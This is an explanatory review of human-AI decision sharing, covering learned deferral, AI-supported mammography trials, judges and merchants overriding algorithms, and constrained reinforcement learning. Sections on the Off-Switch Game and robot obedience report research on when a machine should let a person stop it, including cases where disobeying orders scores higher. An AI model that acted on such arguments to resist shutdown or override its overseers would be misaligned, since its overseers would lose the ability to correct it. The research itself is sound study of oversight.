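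If the model is 90% likely to be right on a yes-or-no question and the expert 80%, the model should answer. But minimising the surrogate means deferring, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an average logarithmic loss of 0.325 on such questions, while the expert's loss is 0.2. In an actual training run, the mismatch had the opposite effect. The network fitted its training images so closely that its logarithmic loss approached zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so it learned never to defer.

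Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. A classifier for K classes gets K + 1 outputs, which the network converts into positive numbers q that add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] × log q(defer).

The first term rewards the network for predicting the right answer, and the second rewards it for deferring if the expert was right. Averaged over cases that look like x, the first term gives each answer a weight equal to its probability, and the second gives deferral a weight of e(x). The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights. Since the weights sum to 1 + e(x), the best output for the most probable answer is p(x)/(1 + e(x)), and the best output for deferral is e(x)/(1 + e(x)). Deferral therefore has the largest output exactly when e(x) > p(x), which is the rule when there is no fee. If the cases in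 the example are yes-or-no questions, the outputs for group A are 0.31 and 0.21 for the two answers and 0.49 for deferral, so the model defers. For the easy cases they are 0.49, 0.05 and 0.46, so the model answers. A more general form of the loss can include a fee.

Consistency guarantees little for a simple model, such as one that can only separate cases with a straight line. A model like that should concentrate on the cases it will keep. But the 2020 loss contains the term −log q(y) for every training case, so it also penalises the model for failing to learn cases that the expert will handle. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, removed this penalty with a new loss:

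−2 log( q(y) + 1[m = y] × q(defer) ).

If the expert was right, the loss is now the same whether the network puts its probability on the right answer, on deferral or on any mixture of the two. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this loss is *realizable-consistent*, meaning that if some permitted classifier and rejector together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. They could not establish whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

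Mozannar and colleagues also prove that, even if a perfect pair of linear functions exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate appreciably below 50%. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier is easy to find if one exists. For moderately sized datasets, they offer an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program that searches for the pair with the fewest training errors. It can also limit the share of cases deferred, which is useful if the expert can take only so many cases a day.

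### How much better learned deferral performs

Most of the experiments in the 2020 paper used simulated experts. In one, the expert recognised the first k of ten classes of small photographs perfectly and guessed on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag compared their method with a simpler one that trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then picks whichever is more confident. Their method was one percentage point more accurate on average, but with only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy against 62.3% for the simpler method.

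Another test simulated an annotator from real people's labels. The new method was 96.3% accurate and the simpler one 95.1%, but the new method deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. It therefore needed about 28 more consultations per hundred images to get 1.2 more correct answers. Neither method's training included a fee for consultations, and at any fee above about 0.04 the simpler method would have had the higher net value.

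The 2023 comparison covers more methods and includes several datasets with real human labels. These are some of its accuracy figures:

| Task | 2023 loss | 2020 loss | Madras-type loss | Deferring when the model is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect linear pair | 97.9% | 89.1% | 99.2% | 88.2% |
| Photographs, simulated expert who knows five classes | 79.5% | 78.5% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
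| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Photographs with heavy noise | 75.5% | 70.7% | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 89.9% |

The Madras-type loss did best on the first task and very badly on the second, so its problem is inconsistency more than an inability to perform well. More surprisingly, the last column shows that deferring whenever the model was unsure, without considering the expert's strengths, gave the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks with human labels, while the 2023 loss came first on three. Many of the differences were a few tenths of a point.

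Modelling the expert helps only if the expert is much better at some hard cases than at others. If the expert had been right 80% of the time in both groups A and B, the model's confidence would have been enough to decide which cases to defer. In Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments with simulated radiologists, predicting their errors helped when the radiologist's accuracy depended on whether the patient had a support device such as a pacemaker, and made no difference otherwise.

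Better uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of cases sent to an expert. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such estimates to a deferral method for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Their system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, a measure that reflects both missed and false diagnoses.

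Average accuracy can hide worse results for particular groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that a classifier or a simulated moderator checked for hate speech and offensive language. They measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the moderator, but it rose to 0.45 when the simpler confidence method divided the work between them. The new loss function did not significantly reduce the gap.

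### Several experts and second opinions

The rule extends easily to several experts. If expert j is right with probability e_j(x) and charges c_j, the system should choose the expert with the highest e_j(x) − c_j, or answer itself if its p(x) is higher. In the example, a specialist who is right on 90% of group B and charges 0.25 would be worth 0.65 there, more than the model's 0.60 or the first expert's 0.55. Training such a system is harder. Mozannar and colleagues note that a surrogate that Keswani and co-authors proposed in 2021 for this setting is not consistent.

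A system can also take an expert's opinion as advice and combine it with its own answer. Suppose the questions in group B are yes-or-no, two experts are each right 65% of the time, and the errors of the model and both experts are independent. With one opinion, the best policy is to follow the expert whenever the two disagree, which raises accuracy from the model's 60% to 65%. With two opinions, a majority vote that includes the model is right 69.6% of the time.

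The second opinion can change the result only if the first expert disagrees with the model, which happens in 47% of cases. Asking the second expert only in those cases gives the same accuracy as always asking both, with an average of 1.47 consultations instead of two. At a fee of 0.05 per consultation, always asking both experts nets 0.596, compared with 0.600 for asking neither and 0.622 for asking the second only after a disagreement. The gain depends on the experts' mistakes being independent, and the second opinion would be worthless if they always made the same ones.

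In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read nearly every woman's X-rays, and difficult cases go to a further discussion. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for roughly 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of radiologists.

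### CoDoC: choosing between the AI and the clinic

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applies learned deferral to this problem. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and DeepMind presented it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It is an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI. A hospital doesn't need to rebuild the AI, because CoDoC learns from the AI's past results and the clinicians' decisions, according to Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer to Human Experts*.

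The system chooses between the AI and the clinicians based on the AI's confidence score. Suppose the AI was right more often than the clinicians on past cases with scores near 0.1, and the clinicians were right more often on those with scores near 0.5. The system would then accept the AI's reading of a new case that scores 0.1 and send one that scores 0.5 to the clinicians.

On data from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, and missed cancers at the same rate. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% at an unchanged rate of missed cases, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. Because these comparisons hold the rate of missed disease fixed, the reductions reflect a better trade-off between false positives and missed cases, not just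 a different threshold.

However, Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical, and the mammograms came from a de-identified dataset. The results show what would have happened if clinicians had read the deferred cases exactly as they had before. A radiologist who sees only the cases an AI finds difficult may read them differently. A rule based on the AI's score also has the limitation shown in the three-group example. Because groups A and B have the same score, the rule would use the expert's average accuracy across both, which is 80%, and defer both.

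*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* reports savings from such a system in another specialty. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at detecting early liver scarring. A system that divided the cases between them needed 74 to 92% fewer assessments by radiologists.

### The MASAI trial

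The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a more cautious division of labour. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

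A radiologist therefore read every examination, and the AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. The AI determined which examinations got a second opinion, and it marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read the images without these marks first. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

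Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the scores throughout. They expected a low-risk score to make false alarms less likely and a high-risk score to make missed cancers less likely. Radiologists did not simply agree with the AI, which was the obvious danger of showing them the scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk category.

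Hernström and colleagues report the results for the whole trial. Its results for cancers found between screenings are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
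| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). There were 83 more recalls but only seven more false positives, and neither increase was statistically significant. AI-supported screening therefore had higher sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) at the same specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), and used far less of the radiologists' time.

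So many second readings were dispensable because examinations with low risk scores contained very few detected cancers. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues counted 208 cancers in the 2,875 examinations that scored 10, or one in 14. The 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7 contained only six detected cancers, or one in about 5,000. A second radiologist could have found very little in those examinations unless the first was missing most of the cancers.

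### Showing that protection has not weakened

The number of cancers found at screening is an incomplete measure of protection because it leaves out those that screening missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive. If reducing human review had made screening less safe, the interval cancer rate should have been higher.

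The designers of a *non-inferiority* trial decide in advance how much worse a new procedure could be than the existing one and still be acceptable. The trial succeeds only if the data rule out anything worse than this margin, so the burden of proof is on the new procedure. An ordinary trial, which tests whether two procedures differ, is unsuitable here because a small trial can easily fail to detect a harmful difference.

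MASAI's margin was 20%, meaning the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate with double reading. Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed, though narrowly. The lower rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the counts (82 with AI and 93 with double reading) but is stronger than the statistics support.

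This result depended on the size of the trial. With a quarter as many women and the same ratio of 0.88, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.49 to 1.58. The difference would not have been significant, but the trial could not have ruled out a 58% increase in interval cancers. People might have taken the lack of a significant difference to mean that the procedures were equivalent, whereas the trial would have failed a non-inferiority test.

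Choosing the margin means deciding how much protection people would give up for a given saving. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. The AI procedure saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, so the margin means accepting up to one more interval cancer for every 2,600 or so readings saved. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin with this balance in mind, but patients might choose a different margin. Using a margin repeatedly is also risky because the losses can compound. If each of three successive software updates were allowed to result in 20% more interval cancers than the version before it, the last could result in 73% more than the original.

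MASAI also had an earlier safeguard. Lång and colleagues analysed results from the first 80,000 women before the interval cancer results were available, and could have halted the trial if detection had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it.

### What the extra cancers mean

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. Screening and the following interval together revealed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours, so, apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers would otherwise have come to light later or never. Detecting a cancer earlier is a benefit, but detecting one that would never have come to light is *overdiagnosis*, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, because each harmless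 tumour found counts as a success.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which had not spread beyond the place where they began and may never do so. There was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next rounds of screening should help to show whether the AI mostly found dangerous tumours early. If it did, the women in its group should later have fewer advanced cancers.

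MASAI also tested two changes together. Removing second readings probably lowers detection a little, and having the AI mark suspicious areas probably raises it. The trial therefore supports the whole procedure, but it doesn't show that a second reader can be removed safely without the marks.

### Experts who change and errors that are hard to count

A deferral rule is based on the expert's past accuracy, but that accuracy may change. In the three-group example, deferring group A helps only while the expert is right more than 70% of the time. If a tired or less experienced replacement is right 65% of the time, the same rule performs worse than no deferral. Experts may also improve. Detection in MASAI was 20% higher with AI in the first analysis and 29% higher in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been learning to use the system. Lång and colleagues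 warn that trust that grows with experience could later become over-reliance.

Estimating an expert's accuracy requires cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one, and these are often scarce. To be reasonably sure that the expert's 65% accuracy in group B is below the 70% needed to justify deferral, one would need about 360 cases from that group, or about 3,600 labelled cases overall, since group B is a tenth of the total. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number needed by training a model on the cases the expert had labelled and using it to predict where the expert would err on the rest, but this only works if the two sets of cases are alike.

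Missed cancers are much rarer than that. At the rate in MASAI's control group, collecting 100 interval cancers requires screening about 57,000 women and waiting two years. By then, the software and some of the radiologists may be different.

Results may also differ outside Sweden. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss, the recall rate rose from 6.2% to 6.6% when AI supported both readers, and cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. That design saved no readings, and its comparison group came from past records instead of random assignment.

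The financial case also varies. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a US modelling study, estimated that AI would cost about $303,000 for each additional year of healthy life, which is above the usual limit. For England, *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms* (2026) found that the highest price worth paying varied more than sixtyfold with the AI's performance in each of two scenarios. A more sensitive AI was not cost-effective if it didn't prevent interval cancers, and MASAI left that benefit uncertain.

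Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. These regions face a selective labels problem, because they no longer learn what a second radiologist would have found in the examinations that get only one reading. Sending a random 2% of those examinations to a second radiologist would still provide this information for a sample. It would add about 1,800 readings per 100,000 women, while the procedure saves 92,000.

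## Human overrides of algorithmic recommendations

A deferral rule passes a case to the expert only when the expert is expected to handle it better than the algorithm. When people can override an algorithm freely, they choose the cases themselves and may override recommendations that were correct. Such overrides reduce performance and may also reduce safety.

### Judges who depart from bail recommendations

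Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the recommendation but did not have to follow it. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

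The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so there is a single standard for a good decision. But a strict judge may see less misconduct just because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different threshold will match it. Any difference reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones.

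By this measure, 90% of the judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Misconduct among the people released by the 90% was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, on a base of about 16%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released defendants at random, though this figure is quite rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

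### Inferring what detained defendants would have done

Court records have the same selective labels problem as the loan records D'Amour described, because only released defendants can commit an offence.

Ignoring the missing outcomes of people the judge detains makes the algorithm look better than it is if the judge is perceptive. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 people, the judge detains 20 of them, and 12 of the other 80 commit misconduct. The observed rate is 15%. If eight of the 20 would also have committed misconduct, the algorithm's true rate is 20%. An analyst who looked only at the 80 would miss the eight cases of misconduct the judge prevented.

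Assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant doesn't settle the matter. Between those extremes, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which in effect assigns judges at random to the cases that come up in a given shift. Apart from chance, judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants. The method has four steps:

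1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cutoff went free, as the algorithm would recommend.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

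The line doesn't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly all low-risk defendants. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants were released. The rate among the 83% whom the judges did release was 15.9%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rate as high as that of the released group. Releasing everyone would thus lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would raise the total from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants because more people would be free.

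### Merchants who overrule ordering software

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from stores. Merchants could override the software and keep a product. For each product, the company followed the software in a random selection of stores and the merchants in the others. This tested both decisions on the same product, which a court cannot do with a defendant. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered profits on mature and declining ones.

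A later experiment had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that merchants at a spare-parts chain raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants adjusted the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm instead of overruling its final decisions. That may explain the difference, but the experiments also involved different products and decisions. In both, merchants were especially useful for products with growing sales, perhaps because past sales are a poor guide to future demand for them.

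Even a merchant with real information can make a forecast worse by overreacting to it. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term is the variation the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant's changes tend to go against the algorithm's errors, and the forecast becomes less noisy only if this reduction is larger than the variation the merchant adds. In the 2025 experiment, the second term was 2,361 and the third was −4,130, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance by about 1,770.

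### People and AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

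| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

The first two rows show how much the result depends on the baseline. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Giving people the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but letting them overrule it lowered accuracy by four points compared with using the AI alone. In a bird identification experiment with the same design, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that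 people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answers. When participants received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them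 could explain these results. Bail judges face a similar obstacle, since they never find out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

### When a machine should let a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that has three options. It can take an action worth U to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about U. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the off switch if U is negative.

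Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the robot knew that U was +10, deferring would gain nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

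The advantage of deferring shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting immediately only when e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, e has to be below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it would be. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. The original game does not account for the person's time, and including it would lower the acceptable error rate further.

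### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person wants. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the average extra value it achieves by acting on its estimate instead of following each order. The paper proves that, with a correct model of the person, the best such robot never does worse than an obedient one, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

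A commuter might tell her car to take the main road on 80% of mornings and the coast road on the rest. The main road is usually worth 10 to her. If her coast road orders are mistakes, and that route is worth only 6, an obedient car gives her an average value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A car that has inferred her preference always takes the main road and gives her 10.

But perhaps she orders the coast road when she needs to stop at a pharmacy there, and the car's model doesn't include pharmacies. On those mornings, the coast road is worth 10 and the main road 2. The obedient car averages 10, and the disobedient one averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The autonomy advantage has changed from +0.8 to −1.6, although the orders are the same in both cases.

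Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks features that matter to the person obeys too little and can do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model is safer, because it makes the robot more obedient while still letting it do better than it would by obeying blindly. They also propose detecting missing features by checking how often the robot would disobey a first order. A robot that adopts whatever preferences make the person's orders most probable should obey nearly every first order, so if it would often disobey, its model is probably incomplete and it should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

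### Reasons to keep overrides that lower the average

The best-documented reason that some human overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations is that people have information the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To test whether judges were using information beyond the recorded facts, they built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from those facts alone. The skilled judges outperformed this second algorithm and the less skilled ones did worse than it, which suggests that the additional information helped the first group and misled the second.

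In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Accountability is another reason to let judges override algorithms, since voters can remove a judge but not an algorithm. The evidence on whether it improves decisions is discouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Recommendations may also shield judges from blame. In *The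 Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, and argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. Having a person answer for the outcome may still be valuable for other reasons, such as giving defendants someone to appeal to, but these studies don't measure that.

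Overrides can also protect against rare failures. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The £0.01 prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. If no such failure occurs during an experiment, the results will not include the benefit of having an overseer who could stop one.

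The off-switch calculation shows that a human overseer can be worth having even if they are wrong eight times as often as the machine. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −100 with probability 0.02, and blocking it is worth 0. A machine that acts immediately is wrong 2% of the time, and its expected value is 7.8. Deferring to a human who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.8 − 11.8e, which is higher as long as e is below about 17%.

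This assumes that the overseer is as likely to notice the rare disaster as to recognise a good action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people lose skill and attention when they supervise systems that rarely need intervention. An overseer who has stopped paying attention adds no protection. Many rare failures are also harder to spot than a price of £0.01.

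### Redesigning the right to override

The most direct evidence supports limiting overrides to certain cases. In the 2025 retail experiment, Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten groups by the previous year's profit. The top three groups accounted for 107% of the total gain from merchants' changes, because changes to some less profitable products lost money. Allowing changes only in those three groups would have raised the gain by about 7% and spared merchants from reviewing the other 70% of products. The researchers found this pattern and calculated the benefit using the same data, so a new trial might well show a smaller improvement.

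Overrides could also be limited by the direction of the change. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Both limits would need an exception for rare failures to be safe, because a product with low profits can still end up priced at £0.01. An automatic alarm for extreme prices could allow overrides again in those cases.

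Requiring a written reason for each override is often recommended, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, advises organisations to require reasons and to check how adjustments turn out. The survey covered how organisations work and did not test what happens when they introduce such a rule. Written reasons would let organisations learn which kinds of override succeed, but they might also discourage a merchant from acting on a sound hunch that is hard to explain.

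Choosing overseers by their record looks promising because the judges differed so much in skill and their skill lasted. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose early results predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's had a rate 0.69 points above it in the later half. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

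A single judge's record is noisy. The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can easily move the rate among 500 people by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the algorithm. It would take roughly 1,100 cases to show that a gap of 2.4 points was not luck. A court that restricted overrides to judges with good records could expect better decisions on average, but it would misclassify some judges.

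Another option is to use a formula to combine a person's judgment with an AI system's output, so that neither has the final word. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems for about 2,100 written medical cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of error. People have to record their own judgment for this to work, so it suits a diagnosis better than an emergency in which someone has to shut the system down.

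## Safety limits in reinforcement learning: the price of a constraint

An override comes after a system has chosen what to do. Developers can also build a safety limit into training, so that the system learns to avoid most dangerous behaviour and an overseer has less to stop. The limit still reduces performance, because some of the behaviour it rules out would have achieved more.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more reward. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed may learn to cut through crowds. A constraint limits how much unsafe behaviour the policy produces on average, while shields and human blockers can stop individual unsafe actions during training.

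### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It describes the situations an agent can be in, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. Every action also receives two separate scores: a reward for progress on the task and a *safety cost* for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for each collision. If R(π) is the average total reward under policy π and C(π) is the average total safety cost, the problem is to

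maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget that a person chooses. The *cost of the constraint* is the best reward attainable without the limit minus the best reward attainable within it.

A designer can set the acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour directly, as a budget, or subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful.

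For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns a reward of 10 and involves one hazard per trip, or a slow route, which earns 6 and involves none. The safety limit is an average of 0.25 hazards per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, it averages a reward of 6 + 4p and meets p hazards per trip. The highest average reward within the limit is 7, at p = 0.25. Without the limit the robot would earn 10, so the limit reduces the average reward by 3.

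### The multiplier as a price

Most methods for solving such problems use the *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a charge:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The *multiplier* λ is zero or more. L is the reward minus λ for each unit of safety cost above the budget, or plus λ for each unit below it. A policy within the budget has no penalty, so its L is at least as high as its reward. The highest L over all policies is therefore an upper limit on the best reward within the budget, whatever the value of λ. The best multiplier makes this limit as low as possible.

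In the example, always taking the fast route gives L = 10 − 0.75λ, and always taking the slow one gives L = 6 + 0.25λ. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 4, where both equal 7, the best reward within the budget. At a lower λ the robot would always take the fast route and break the limit, and at a higher λ it would always take the slow route and leave its budget unused.

The multiplier also measures the reward gained per extra unit of permitted safety cost. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.30 hazards lets the robot earn a reward of 7.2 instead of 7, a gain of 4 per additional hazard.

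Suppose engineers find a careful route that earns 9 with 0.1 hazards. The best policy takes it on five trips out of six and the fast route on the sixth, which earns about 9.17 and still averages 0.25 hazards. The constraint now reduces earnings by about 0.83 instead of 3, and its price falls from 4 to about 1.11 per hazard. With only the original two routes, the robot would have needed a budget of 0.79 hazards to earn as much. The careful route improves the trade-off curve itself instead of just moving the robot along the old one, as a looser budget would.

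The price depends on the budget as well as the routes. If the budget is below 0.1, the robot must mix the careful route with the slow one, and the price jumps to 30 per hazard. The price is zero when the budget is 1 or more, because the limit then has no effect.

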